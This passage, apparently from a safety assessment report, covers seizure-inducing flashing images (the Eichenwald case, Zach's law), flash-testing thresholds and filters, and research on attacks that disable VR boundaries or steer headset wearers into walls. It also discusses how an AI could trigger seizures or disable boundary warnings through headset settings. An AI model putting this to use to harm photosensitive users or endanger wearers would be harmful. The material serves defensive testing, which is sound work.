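Prosecutors still had trouble finding an offence that fit. Federal authorities first charged Rivello with cyberstalking, which can carry up to ten years in prison. ABA Journal's *Federal prosecutors drop charges against man accused of causing a journalist's seizure* reports that his lawyer argued the allegations did not amount to that crime. The charge was dismissed in November 2017 at the prosecutors' request, according to *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet* (Curriden, 2017). They kept the right to file it again.

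A Texas charge of aggravated assault with a deadly weapon remained. According to the ABA Journal, the criminal complaint listed an electronic device, the GIF and Rivello's hands as the weapon. Raw Story's *Trump-loving troll who attacked veteran reporter Kurt Eichenwald will plead guilty* (2019) cited a Dallas newspaper's report that he would plead guilty that December. The court then moved the hearing to 31 January 2020. Whether he pleaded guilty and what sentence he received are harder to establish than the result of the civil case.

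Eichenwald had sued Rivello for damages in April 2017. One of his claims was battery, which in American law means harmful or offensive contact with another person. Rivello's side replied that he had never touched Eichenwald. In *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018), Judge James Bredar of the federal court in Maryland let the battery claim go ahead, reasoning that a GIF consists of light that strikes the viewer's eyes. He dismissed a separate claim for purposeful infliction of bodily harm, as ABA Journal's *Sending a flashing GIF to provoke a seizure can constitute battery* reports.

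Rivello agreed to a $100,000 judgment against him, which the court entered on 10 September 2020 (Mealey's, 2020). The 2018 ruling is useful because it treats an image on a screen as physical contact, and Lieberman had called it "an incredibly important precedent". But it is one trial judge's decision about whether a claim could proceed, so other courts need not follow it, and the case ended before a jury could consider the point.

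### The attacks of 2019 and 2020, and Zach's law

In November 2019, during National Epilepsy Awareness Month, people sent strobing GIFs and videos to followers of the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account. The foundation reported 30 such attacks in the first week of the month, and Samsel writes that the images went to thousands of followers. How many people they harmed is unknown. Many of the followers were likely to have epilepsy, and the senders reached them without breaking into any account.

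The foundation complained to the local authorities and to the US Attorney's Office in Maryland. Twitter told CyberScoop that users could switch off autoplay, the feature that starts videos without a click, and that its GIF search returned no results for "seizure". It also said it would permanently suspend accounts dedicated to causing harm offline. Switching off autoplay only helps users who know about the setting in advance, and restricting the GIF search doesn't stop an attacker who already has a file.

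A similar attack in Britain in 2020 led to a new law. Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society when strangers flooded the charity's Twitter account with flashing images. Zach was unharmed, but Scottish Legal News' *England introduces world-first ban on ‘epilepsy-trolling’* reports that some people around the world said they had seizures after viewing the images. In remarks published by the charity, its chief executive, Clare Pelham, recalled feeling "helpless" because the attackers were "beyond the reach of the law".

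The charity campaigned for a specific offence, and Parliament created one in section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it as sending or showing flashing images to people with epilepsy with the intent to cause a seizure, alarm or distress. The Act adds further conditions for a conviction. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to The Independent. The government used the campaign's name for the offence, "Zach's law", when it announced in *Cyberflashing, epilepsy-trolling and fake news to put online abusers behind bars* that the offence had come into force.

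If the attack on Eichenwald had happened in England under this law, prosecutors would not have needed to argue that a GIF is a deadly weapon. They would still have had to prove the sender's intent, which is much easier if he wrote it down than if he says he was sharing a joke. Prosecutors have used other offences from the same package. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes an early conviction for cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted sexual images. As of late 2026, no prosecution for sending flashing images seems to have attracted similar attention, though minor criminal cases often go unreported.

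The intent requirement also limits how far the offence applies to AI. It would presumably cover a person who used an AI to send such images to someone with epilepsy. It would not cover a coding error, or a model that flashes the screen because flashing holds people's attention, unless somebody intended the result.

### What an AI would change

People made or chose the flashing images in all of these cases. None of them is evidence that an AI has caused a seizure, so the risk from an AI has to be judged by comparison with these cases.

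More skill would not have helped the attackers much. The people who attacked the forum in 2008 and the charities' followers in 2019 and 2020 used a website's ordinary posting functions, and Twitter endangered viewers by accident. The difficult part was getting the image in front of someone susceptible, which required an open forum, a victim who had written about his illness, or a charity with a public list of followers. An AI that composes what people see already has that access to every user. Making the model less capable would not reduce this risk much, but checking its images before they are displayed could.

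An AI may also find out who is vulnerable more easily than the attackers could, because a user may mention epilepsy to an assistant while asking about medication. Researchers have also inferred some facts about health from headset movements, although detecting photosensitivity this way would be much harder. An assistant could use what it knows to protect users by avoiding flashing effects for anyone who has mentioned the condition. But some people do not know they have it, so the protection has to be on for everyone.

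An AI seems more likely to trigger seizures by accident than in a deliberate attack. The makers of the *Pokémon* episode used flashing images to make an explosion exciting, and Twitter used them to draw attention to its music campaign. A model that developers reward for catching attention could start using them for the same reason. Training it to refuse malicious requests would not prevent this, because no one would have asked it to cause harm.

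Accidents with generated displays would also be harder to discover. Millions of people saw the same cartoon in 1997, the ambulances made the problem obvious within hours, and the broadcaster could withdraw the episode. Twitter's critics could point to particular clips. But a page or scene that an AI composes for one person may appear only once. If that person has a seizure, nobody else can confirm what was on the display, and the company has nothing to take down. Ofcom's reliance on complaints would therefore work badly. A company would need to record what its AI displayed, or at least enough to reconstruct the image, and that record would raise privacy problems.

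If the flashing is inside a headset, even people in the same room would not see it. They might notice the wearer fall without knowing that the display was still running, so they would have no particular reason to take the headset off. It is uncertain how much more dangerous this is than flashing on a television. Gómez-Galán and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that virtual reality headsets produce stimuli "that no broadcasting code had foreseen", and that good data are still lacking on safety limits for the newest devices.

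## Testing and filtering flashing images

Most published limits on flashing images were written for televisions and desktop monitors. Software can check these limits automatically, but a tester who applies the same numbers to a headset can approve an image that breaks the rule the numbers are based on.

### What the limits count

A flash is a pair of opposite changes in brightness, such as a rise followed by a fall. The usual rule for websites is criterion 2.3.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes and many countries have built into their accessibility regulations. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold*, a change counts if it is at least 10% of the maximum brightness and the darker picture is below 80% of the maximum. Brightness here means relative luminance, a weighted sum of red, green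 and blue light. A tester must convert pixel values into amounts of light before calculating this sum, because a value halfway up the scale gives only about a fifth of full light.

A page passes if it never flashes more than three times within any one second, or if the flashing area covers at most 0.006 steradians within any 10-degree field of view. Steradians measure how much of the view something covers as seen from the eye, and 0.006 is a quarter of a circle 10 degrees across. W3C uses 10 degrees because that is roughly the width of central vision, where flashing affects the brain most.

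Red has its own rule because flashing that involves a deep red can trigger seizures even when the brightness barely changes. Under W3C's working definition, a colour is saturated red if the red channel supplies at least 80% of the combined light from the red, green and blue channels. A change to or from such a colour counts towards a red flash if the two colours are far enough apart on a standard colour chart. The tester counts red flashes separately and applies the same limits on rate and area. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that the formula also includes a reddish orange and a nearly black colour, so the red test probably gives some false alarms.

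Broadcasters use slightly different limits. ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts a brightness change of 20 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) towards a flash when the darker picture is below 160 cd/m². On a screen whose white measures 200 cd/m², these figures match W3C's percentages. The important difference is that the ITU allows flashing on up to 25% of the screen, however much of the viewer's vision that screen fills.

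The ITU guidance also covers two hazards that the WCAG criterion leaves out. Some people react to bold stripes that do not flash, so a pattern of more than five pairs of light and dark stripes is potentially harmful if it fills over 40% of the screen, or over 25% if it flashes or changes direction. A virtual room with striped walls could therefore meet the WCAG criterion and still be a problem. A flashing sequence longer than five seconds might also be a risk, even when it meets every other limit.

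An annex to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) sets nearly the same limits for British television. According to Epilepsy Action's *Creating Accessible Visual Content for People with Epilepsy*, Ofcom's rules let broadcasters exceed these limits if following them isn't reasonably practicable, the flashing is editorially justified, and viewers are warned first. But W3C's *No flashing over threshold*, a draft for the next version of WCAG, notes that people often miss warnings, especially children who may not be able to read.

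The international standard ISO 9241-391, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2016), applies to images on electronic displays in general. It adopts the 20 cd/m² change and the quarter-screen limit, but according to a note in the standard, the underlying data came from screens of at most 60 inches and 200 cd/m². A headset may fall within the standard's scope, but its field of view is well outside the range covered by those data.

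Meeting the limits does not make a picture safe for everyone. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a model which predicted that, if programmes met the British limits of 2001, 0.1% of the people who would react to the worst possible flicker on a 60-inch television would still be at risk. In the model, the limit on flash rate protects the most people, followed by the limits on brightness and then area. This ranking matters for headsets, where the area limit is the easiest to get wrong.

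### A worked example for a headset

Suppose a headset shows 25 pixels per degree. One square degree then holds 25 × 25 = 625 pixels. A steradian is about 3,283 square degrees, so the area limit works out as follows:

0.006 × 3,283 ≈ 19.7 square degrees

19.7 × 625 ≈ 12,300 pixels

For known displays, W3C's *Technique G176* treats the central field as a rectangle of 10 by 7.5 degrees. That method would give about 11,700 pixels, so the two figures agree within about 5%. A tester should count pixels in the picture for one eye and check each eye's picture separately. Pixel density also varies across many headset lenses, so the tester should use the density where the flashing appears.

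For general web pages, W3C offers a ready-made limit of 21,824 pixels. It assumes a 15- to 17-inch monitor with 1,024 by 768 pixels, viewed from 22 to 26 inches away. The central field covers about 341 by 256 pixels on that monitor, and a quarter of that is 21,824. W3C notes that the number is also safe on sharper monitors, where the same pixels make a smaller image. But the headset has fewer pixels per degree than the old monitor, which has about 34, so 21,824 pixels cover about 35 square degrees in the headset, nearly 1.8 times the angular limit.

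Other published figures are worse. W3C's page on the criterion mentions a flashing area of 87,296 pixels, the whole 341-by-256 block, although the criterion allows only a quarter of it. The U.S. Access Board's *Flashing*, which gives instructions for testing federal websites and software, also permits the full block. The table compares these figures with the limit in the example headset. A CSS pixel, used in the third row, is a web design unit that represents a fixed angle of about 0.0213 degrees.

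| Area a tester might allow | Where the figure comes from | Size in the headset |
|---|---|---|
| 12,300 pixels | 0.006 steradians at 25 pixels per degree | The limit |
| 21,824 pixels | W3C's shortcut for an older monitor | 1.8 times the limit |
| 43,264 pixels | A quarter of a block of 416 by 416 CSS pixels, which Jordan and Vanderheiden propose for unknown screens | 3.5 times the limit |
| 87,296 pixels | The full block in W3C's explanation and the U.S. Access Board's instructions | 7.1 times the limit |
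| A quarter of the view | ITU, Ofcom and ISO | More than 80 times the limit, for a view of 90 by 90 degrees |

The last row shows why the broadcast rule is unusable in a headset. Using a model, Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that if a quarter of the screen flashed at the worst rate and contrast, 12% of people with photosensitive epilepsy would respond to an old 20-inch television, 42% to a 65-inch one and 100% to a headset. They recommend the WCAG area limit for headsets.

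Now suppose an AI assistant draws a warning panel in this headset, 150 pixels wide and 100 high, and the panel blinks four times in one second. Its relative luminance switches between 0.05 and 0.60 on a scale where white is 1, and it contains no saturated red. A tester would check it like this:

1. The panel makes eight changes in a second, or four flashes, which is over the limit of three.
2. Each change is 0.55, well above 0.10, and the darker state is below 0.80, so all the flashes count.
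3. The panel covers 15,000 pixels, or 24 square degrees, and fits inside one 10-degree field. That is about 0.0073 steradians, over the limit of 0.006.

The panel fails, even though it looks a little smaller than a bank card held at arm's length. It would have passed the web shortcut, since its 15,000 pixels are below the limit of 21,824, and it would have easily passed the broadcast rule, since it fills well under 1% of the view.

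Shrinking the panel to 120 by 100 pixels would bring it just under the limit, but it would exceed the limit again if the wearer leaned closer. Slowing it to two blinks a second would work at any distance. W3C also has a stricter criterion, 2.3.2, which allows no more than three flashes a second at any size or brightness. That would be too strict for films and games, where a single flickering pixel could fail, but buttons and alerts seldom need to blink that fast. Applying the stricter rule to them would restrict designers very little, and the tester could skip the conversion.

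### How analysers work and what they miss

Jordan and Vanderheiden cite an estimate that checking a minute of suspect video by eye, frame by frame, could take a person 30 to 60 minutes. Automatic analysers have done this since 2001, when the commercial Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer (HardingFPA) appeared. These analysers calculate the brightness of each part of a frame, compare it with earlier frames, and look for areas that get brighter or darker together. They add up those areas, count the reversals within a moving one-second window, and check for saturated red separately.

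The best-known free analyser is PEAT, from the Trace Center at the University of Maryland, where Jordan and Vanderheiden work. It uses an older version of the Harding engine. The university's download page warns that PEAT's capture function does not always work and that it cannot read some newer video formats. In December 2024 the centre announced in *Publication of TRACE Research on Photosensitive Epilepsy Guidelines* (2024) that it had begun work on an open-source replacement. A University of Washington guide quotes the centre as having no release date for the replacement, and advises anyone who suspects that content flashes too fast to assume that it does.

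Many analysers compare each frame only with the one before, so they can miss flashes at high frame rates. At 90 frames a second, a change that looks sudden to a person may spread over several frames, and each step may be too small to count. Jordan and Vanderheiden propose counting any change that takes 66 milliseconds or less, which is about six frames at that speed. They would also treat areas that change within 20 milliseconds of each other as one flash. They call both figures working values because no experiment on photosensitivity has tested them.

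Movement causes false alarms because running feet or a passing train can make the same pixels alternate between light and dark without looking like flashing to a viewer. HardingFPA corrects for movement before it counts flashes, but the standards give no usable threshold for when fast movement becomes flicker. In a headset, every turn of the head shifts the whole picture. The device already tracks the head, so an analyser inside it could work out how much of the change came from the wearer's movement.

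Tools also use different criteria. PhotosensitivityPal, a prototype browser extension for checking short animations, uses a quarter of the screen as its area limit. IRIS, which the games company Electronic Arts released in 2023, does not strictly follow any of the international standards. Barbu, Banda and Katz trained a neural network to detect and soften flashing, using ordinary videos with artificially added flashes. They had untrained viewers rate the results and did not compare them with the guidelines, as Jordan and Vanderheiden note. Buyers therefore have little information about how many dangerous sequences an analyser misses. Agreement with a standard is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for the effect on photosensitive people.

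The standards are changing. W3C has kept the present thresholds in its draft but cautions that the exact values are likely to change before publication. A second edition of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* is also in draft. An assessor should record which version of a standard a product was tested against, since W3C's red-flash threshold already differs between older and newer versions of WCAG.

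### Checking what an AI draws live

When an AI composes a scene while the wearer looks at it, there is no finished file for an analyser to check. Video games have had this problem for years. ISO acknowledges in a note to the 2016 standard that its requirements apply to typical sequences of play and cannot cover everything a player might do. Jordan and Vanderheiden give the example of a player who creates a flashing effect by looking rapidly back and forth, or by moving close to a bright or reflective object.

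Testing each piece of a scene in advance doesn't solve this. In the example headset, two side-by-side panels of 8,000 pixels each would pass alone, but if they blink together they cover 16,000 pixels and fail. A video in a floating window can pass at two metres and fail at one, because halving the distance makes the window about four times as large in the wearer's view. Brightness settings also matter. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that a change of 20 cd/m² on a screen with a maximum of 200 becomes about 50 on a screen with a maximum of 500.

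The check therefore has to run on the final composed frame, which is the picture for each eye after the system has combined every window and virtual object with any camera video. The checker also needs the display's actual brightness and pixel density. An app can't do this reliably by itself because it usually has no access to what other apps are drawing.

Even the final frame omits the room behind the picture in display glasses, because the software does not draw it. A panel can also flicker while the picture stays the same, because some displays dim by switching their light on and off very quickly. To catch that flicker, a tester would need to measure the light at the lens at different brightness settings.

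A program that checks live images also has very little time. A headset running at 90 frames a second shows a new frame every 11 milliseconds, and the picture has to keep up with the user's head movements, so the checker can't hold frames back for a second to see what comes next. It may not need to, because the limits allow three flashes. A checker that keeps track of the past second could let those through and soften the change that would complete a fourth. In principle this adds no delay beyond the computing time, but it wouldn't protect the rare person who reacts to a single flash.

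It is less clear how to soften the flashes. Blanking or freezing the display would be a poor choice for somebody who is walking. Limiting the change in brightness and toning down the red seem better suited to a headset. Jordan and Vanderheiden list these among the options and call for research on which work and which people will accept.

### Filters in use

The best-documented filter is Apple's Dim Flashing Lights, which the company added to its phones, television boxes and computers in 2023. According to Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023), the software calculates each frame's average brightness and compares it with the level to which the viewer's eyes have probably adapted. It then picks out fluctuations at rates known to cause discomfort, adds them up over a brief interval and converts the total into a risk score. The higher the score, the more the software reduces the video's contrast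 and brightness. A separate step keeps it from reacting to ordinary cuts between scenes.

The filter works from an average, which makes it fast but limits what it can detect. If one part of the picture brightens while another darkens, the changes can cancel out, and the filter cannot detect an alternation between two colours of equal brightness. Apple acknowledges that the first few flashes in a sequence may get through undimmed, because the filter works in real time and must detect the risk before it can act. Its calculations use standard screen sizes for a watch, a phone and a laptop, the largest of which is 45 degrees wide, about half the width of a headset's view.

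Apple's support text, quoted in AppleInsider's *tvOS 16.4 & iOS 16.4 have a new safety feature*, also restricts the filter to "supported video content", so users can't assume that it covers a page or scene that an AI draws. According to Apple's developer documentation, other apps can read the setting and show a version without flashing. An AI that generates interfaces could do the same if its developers gave it access to the setting. But users have to switch dimming on, and people who have never had a seizure have no reason to. W3C's draft would still count content that respects such a setting as avoiding flashing.

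Social media companies have mostly changed what people can upload, find or play. In December 2019, after the attacks on the Epilepsy Foundation's followers, Twitter stopped users from adding animated PNGs to tweets. These looping images played even for people who had switched autoplay off. The Epilepsy Society told the image library GIPHY that trolls were using its GIFs and that searches for many epilepsy-related terms returned flashing images. In response, GIPHY deleted the GIFs the charity had identified, gave the charity a fast-track reporting line and added moderation.

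TikTok automatically screens uploaded videos for dangerous images and lets users skip the videos it flags. This is closer to what a generated interface needs, because it doesn't depend on somebody finding the image first. In 2022, the video-call service Zoom added a dimming function for flashing in shared screens, where, as in a headset, nobody can check the picture beforehand.

There is little evidence that filtering protects people, but it is encouraging. Researchers in Japan built a filter that smoothed out rapid changes between frames, and in a study published in 2000 it eliminated the abnormal brain response in all 11 photosensitive patients. That is a small sample, and a filter that failed one patient in five would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding with all 11. The ITU suggests putting filters of this type in television sets for the most susceptible viewers, and warns that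 stronger protection blurs the picture more. According to Jordan and Vanderheiden, as of 2024 neither Apple's filter nor the one in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, had been formally tested with photosensitive people.

Kothari and Srivastava's *Flikcer* (2021), a browser extension, removes flashing frames from videos. Users choose from three strengths, since removing more frames makes a video safer but leaves less to watch. That trade-off is tolerable for a video clip, but in a headset, dropping frames would make the view stutter as the wearer moved.

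The evidence for the broadcast limits is also indirect. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports a decline in seizures attributed to television after Japan introduced the limits, but safer televisions or more cautious producers could explain some of it.

Research on headsets has hardly begun. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a 2022 study in which VR headsets produced the same kind of abnormal brain response in photosensitive patients as the lamps that doctors use for diagnosis. They also found no case report in the medical literature of a VR system causing a photosensitive seizure. That is only weak reassurance, because doctors do not write up every seizure and relatively few people use headsets. *Visually-provoked seizures* (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), the Epilepsy Foundation's latest expert consensus, advises makers of virtual reality images, among others, to avoid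 bright flashing and certain stripes. It recommends using either signal analysis or trained human inspectors to find them, but only signal analysis could keep up with an AI that generates images live.

In another study cited by Jordan and Vanderheiden, researchers interviewed five photosensitive people about VR. The participants doubted that they could keep themselves safe in it. They were interested in better warnings, in adjusting the virtual environment, and in letting a trusted relative or friend share the view and control it.

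## Checking whether a headset can move its wearer into danger

Anyone who walks around in a closed headset can hit a wall or fall down the stairs, whereas flashing images endanger only the small share of users who are photosensitive. The wearer cannot see the room, so the headset has to detect the edge of the safe area and warn them in time. In experiments, people seldom noticed when the virtual scene led them somewhere else, so that warning is their main protection.

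### How the warning works

On many headsets, the wearer uses a controller to trace the edge of the clear floor space before starting. The headset stores this outline and keeps estimating its own position from cameras and motion sensors. When the wearer gets close to the edge, the headset draws translucent walls in the scene. According to the news site UploadVR, the Meta Quest 2, Pico 4 and HTC Vive XR Elite also fade to a camera view of the room when the wearer steps outside the boundary.

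A system like this compares the headset's estimated position with a stored outline of the free area instead of measuring the distance to the wall, so the warning can come too late if a program has changed the outline or the headset has misjudged its position. It also doesn't cover a chair moved into the free area after the outline was stored.

Wearers often don't notice that they have walked further than the scene suggests, even though their muscles and inner ears still register movement. *False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that people judge their movement well from moment to moment but are much worse at keeping track of their whole path, so they correct small mismatches between seen and felt movement without realising it. They also tend to believe their eyes when their hand appears to be somewhere other than where they feel it.

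A larger mismatch can make people ill. If the scene moves while the body stays still, the eyes register movement but the inner ear does not, which can cause dizziness, nausea and tired eyes. Ordinary faults such as a lagging picture can cause the same symptoms. *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick* (Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy, 2019) cites a report that children's balance was worse immediately after 20 minutes in VR. The boundary doesn't prevent falls, because a dizzy person can fall inside the safe area.

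### The human joystick experiment

In one of the first security studies of consumer VR, Casey and colleagues tested the HTC Vive and the Oculus Rift, assuming that an attacker had already taken over the PC that ran the headset. They changed or hid the boundary, moved the scene to disorient wearers, covered their view with images they could not remove, and led them to a chosen spot in the real room. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (2024), a review of research on XR devices, still sorts immersive attacks into these four kinds.

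The attacks faced few defenses. SteamVR, the software from the games company Valve that ran the Vive, stored the outline of the safe area unencrypted and did not check it for tampering. The Rift had some extra protection because, when it ran through SteamVR, it had two boundaries, Valve's and its own, and the attack changed only Valve's. Casey and colleagues expected a similar attack to work on the Rift's own boundary, but they did not try it. They also write that the disorientation attack caused a seasick feeling and worsened balance, but they do not say how many people experienced this.

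The researchers tested the fourth attack, which they named the "human joystick", on 64 people recruited to play VR games. They did not tell the players the study's real purpose until afterwards. Each person played one of five games in a room 3.4 metres square. After at least one normal round, the software slowly slid the whole virtual scene towards a point 1.9 metres in front of the starting position. Players who wanted to stay in the same place in the game had to move with it.

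Fifty-seven of the 64 people reached the point, and 56 of those did not know that anything had moved them. Six others neither reached it nor noticed the shift. Only two people noticed, and one of them went along with it anyway. Thirteen players hit a wall and said they had not realized until then that they had gone far from where they started.

Players had to follow the scene themselves, so the result depended on whether the game gave them a reason to. In four of the games, players had to stand in a certain place or gained an advantage from it, and 51 of 54 reached the point unaware. The fifth was a shooting game that people could play while standing in one place, and only five of ten reached the point unaware. Players who had used VR before took about as long to get there as beginners. The data give no sign that experience protects people, although Casey and colleagues misread their p-value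 of 0.919 as a 91.9% probability that the two groups were alike.

The team switched off the boundary before the games began, since players would otherwise have walked through its warning walls. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't notice a slow shift, but it didn't test whether a shift can get them past a working boundary. Access to the boundary is therefore the most important thing for an assessor to check.

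### What the makers have changed

Casey and colleagues advised makers to encrypt the boundary data, restrict who could change it and have users approve programs from outside the official store. It is unclear how far Valve followed this advice. *Researchers Break into Popular Virtual Reality App* (Hennessey, 2019) reports fixes made after the group's work, but these were to Bigscreen, an app for watching films together, in which the group had found a way to eavesdrop on users.

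Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, keeps a copy of the file that lists the functions programs can call in SteamVR. The copy from January 2026 still includes functions for replacing the boundary. SteamVR may now check which programs use them, but the file doesn't show whether it does. The question also matters for Valve's latest headset, the Steam Frame, which went on sale on 14 September 2026, according to iFixit's *Steam Frame*, and can run SteamVR games.

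Meta requires a boundary in fully immersive apps but lets developers remove it in mixed reality, where the wearer sees the room through cameras. Meta first allowed this only for selected developers and later for all of them, according to UploadVR. The feature is supported on the Quest 2, Quest 3, Quest 3S and Quest Pro, according to Meta's *Boundaryless* (2026). An app with no immersive scenes can run without a boundary throughout. Other apps can ask the system to hide it temporarily, and the system first checks that the camera view is on, according to Meta's *Boundaryless Mode for Mixed Reality in Unity* (2026).

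This improves on the 2019 arrangement because the app can only request the change and the system decides. The Khronos Group, which publishes the OpenXR standard for XR software, documents the same request and notes that the system may refuse it, for example when the app completely hides the real surroundings. An app that hides nearly all of them is a harder case, and UploadVR acknowledged that such an app might technically get the boundary removed.

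Meta also makes developers responsible for making sure an app is safe to use without a boundary. This is a problem when an AI composes the scene, because the developer has not seen what the wearer will see.

*How to disable the Boundary on Meta Quest Devices*, by Gallardo, describes another way to remove the boundary on a Quest, using a switch in the device's settings that becomes available in developer mode. An AI that could operate the settings menu of a headset in this mode could use the switch instead of requesting the change through an app.

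Apple gives its users less choice. The Vision Pro sets the boundary automatically, fades out the virtual scene as the wearer moves beyond it, and also reveals the room when the wearer moves faster than a brisk walk. Users cannot change the size of the boundary or switch off these reactions, so they cannot weaken the protection out of impatience. An assistant that works through the ordinary settings presumably cannot weaken it either.

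### Redirected walking and its misuse

Researchers have been steering VR wearers without their noticing for years, usually to let them explore a large virtual building inside an ordinary room. In redirected walking, the software turns the virtual scene slightly as the person walks. The person corrects for the turn and walks in a curve while believing the path is straight. Related methods guide the hand so that one real block can stand in for several virtual ones.

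In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022), Tseng, Khamis and colleagues asked how somebody could misuse these techniques. They considered an app that the wearer installs willingly and that has only the access any VR app gets, whereas Casey and colleagues had started from a hacked PC. Such an app could pass off harmful steering as a normal part of the game.

The study included two workshops, each with four researchers and designers. The participants imagined VR as it might be in 10 to 20 years and came up with 19 scenarios in which it injures somebody. In seven of these, the app steered the wearer's steps or arm movements, for instance towards a staircase or a busy road. In others, the app showed virtual objects with no real counterpart or hid real ones. Falls and punches were the most common causes of injury.

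The team also built two demonstration apps from published research. One could make a wearer miss a step, and the other could make wearers hit their own headset with a controller. The researchers didn't test either app on participants because the risk of injury was too high. Their work shows that the published techniques are enough to build such an app, but it doesn't measure how often one would hurt people. The researchers say their method also cannot show how likely such attacks are.

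A working boundary would stop some of these scenarios. Redirected walking doesn't change the outline of the safe area, so if an app steers a wearer towards the stairs, they should still get a warning at the edge. But the boundary can't stop a wearer from stumbling over a real step inside the safe area or colliding with a person who has walked into it, and some mixed-reality apps have no boundary. Tseng and colleagues point out that steering someone is harder with transparent glasses, because wearers can see how they are really moving. Headsets that show the room through cameras don't offer that protection, because the software controls the whole picture.

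The workshop participants also thought it mattered whether victims would realise the app was responsible. Somebody who trips while wearing a headset may well blame their own clumsiness and never complain. The maker would then not hear about the problem, and the app would stay in the store.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the platform compare the wearer's real movements with those shown in the scene, and step in when the two differ too much. The platform could also provide a library of approved redirection methods, so that honest developers would not need to write their own. They also propose using only steering strong enough for the wearer to notice. This would make the illusion less convincing, but wearers would know when an app was turning them.

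### Misleading the headset from outside

Jiang and colleagues disturbed the headset's sensors with physical signals from nearby equipment, without altering the software. They tested five devices: two Quest 2 headsets with different system versions, a Quest 3, a Pico 4 Pro and Google Cardboard (a simple holder for a phone). Each was vulnerable to at least one of the three attacks they tried. Twenty people aged 18 to 35 took part in the wider study without knowing that it was about security.

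In the walking test, participants hurried towards a virtual target near the edge of a safe zone 2.25 metres long. The disturbance made the headset misjudge its position. The boundary shifted with the error, so its warning was in the wrong place and useless. Over 15 trials, people walked an average of 0.597 metres beyond the real edge, far enough to hit a wall half a metre past it. The researchers used flat, open ground and only marked where the danger would have been.

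The researchers tested separately whether people would notice. Ten volunteers familiar with VR walked through a virtual room while software made their movement in the scene slower than their real movement. When the mismatch was comparable to what the outside signal could cause, only one of the ten reported that something was wrong, though the researchers had asked them all to mention anything unusual.

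Another test made the picture shake. Fifteen people rated their dizziness from 0 (no discomfort) to 3 (severe), and the average was 1.67, between mild and moderate. Jiang and colleagues report no rating from the same people in an undisturbed headset, so some of that discomfort may have come from just wearing a headset.

The danger extends beyond the wearer. In a third test, volunteers controlled a robotic arm through the Pico headset's controller, and the disturbance moved the end of the arm an average of 0.626 metres off course. The researchers suggest that such an error could be fatal in remote surgery. A surgical system would probably have safeguards that a laboratory arm lacks, but an assessment of any headset that controls machinery should still cover the machinery.

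The attack equipment had a range of little more than two metres, and the attacker needed to know the headset model in advance. The study left out the Vision Pro and mixed-reality devices like Microsoft's HoloLens. The researchers also assumed that the wearer was fully immersed and could not see the room, although the Quest 3 can show it through its cameras. Jiang and colleagues told the makers about the weaknesses but had received no reply when they submitted the paper.

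They also built a possible defence, a cheap module that vibrates when the motion sensor registers movement that the wearer isn't making. Five volunteers tried the headset under attack, first without the module and then with it. Their average score for how quickly they reported a problem rose from 1.8 to 3.2 on a four-point scale. A score of 3.2 corresponds to noticing within about a minute, which is much too slow for somebody who is walking. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since the volunteers had already experienced the attack when they tried the module. Jiang and colleagues propose a program that compares the motion sensor with the camera picture, which might react faster, but they did not test it.

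### What an AI would add

In one of these experiments the attacker needed control of a PC, and in the other someone had to bring equipment close to the wearer. An AI that composes the scene needs neither, because it decides where the target or open door appears and the wearer willingly walks there. Game designers have the same power, but testers can play their levels before release, which isn't possible with a scene that an AI generates on the spot.

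The AI could also adjust to the wearer. Rosenberg compares a feedback loop to a thermostat, and the comparison fits much better here than it did in the coffeehouse, because the AI's goal would be a position in the room and the headset measures the wearer's position many times a second. If the wearer stopped following, the AI could move the target or wait for a better moment. Casey and colleagues, by contrast, slid the scene the same way for everyone.

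All of this is inference, because none of these experiments used an AI to steer anyone. Adjusting the shift to what players do might add little in games where 51 of 54 players followed one that wasn't adjusted. It would probably matter more for people like those who stood still in the shooting game.

An AI that only supplies content to an app can lead a wearer to the edge of the boundary, but the warning will appear there if the boundary is working. An AI with access to the system settings might be able to turn the warning off. An AI that controls the tracking software could in principle cause the same kind of position error that Jiang and colleagues caused from outside, and the boundary would move with the error.

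Accidents seem at least as likely as deliberate steering. A model that developers reward for exciting games could learn to put targets far apart and give players little time to reach them. Players would then run towards the edge of the safe area, some too fast to stop when the warning appeared.

### Testing the boundary

An assessor should first find out whether an app can alter or hide the boundary. Developer documentation lists the requests an app may make, but it is better to try them on the device, with the AI the product will use. The operating system should grant or refuse each request, and the app should not be able to override it. On a Quest, developer mode should be off. If the headset runs from a PC, the assessor must also check the PC, because other programs on it may be able to access the VR software. For a mixed-reality app without a boundary, the assessor should check how much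 of the room stays visible when the scene is busiest.

The warning also has to work independently of the app. A simple test is to freeze the app while a volunteer walks slowly towards the edge of the safe area, on open floor and with a helper beside them. The walls or the camera view should appear as usual. But passing does not prove that the warning is independent of the tracking. In the *False Reality* experiment, the boundary system was still running but had the wrong position.

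A second safeguard is valuable because a headset that detects obstacles directly could protect the wearer even if the stored outline was wrong. When Casey and colleagues hid the Vive's boundary, the front camera could still come on as the player approached an obstacle, if the player had enabled this feature. Before the Vision Pro went on sale, UploadVR reported that, according to Apple's design guidelines, the system can stop an immersive scene when someone gets too close to a physical object. The assessor can test for this kind of safeguard by setting up the boundary and then placing something soft, such as a large cushion, inside the safe area.

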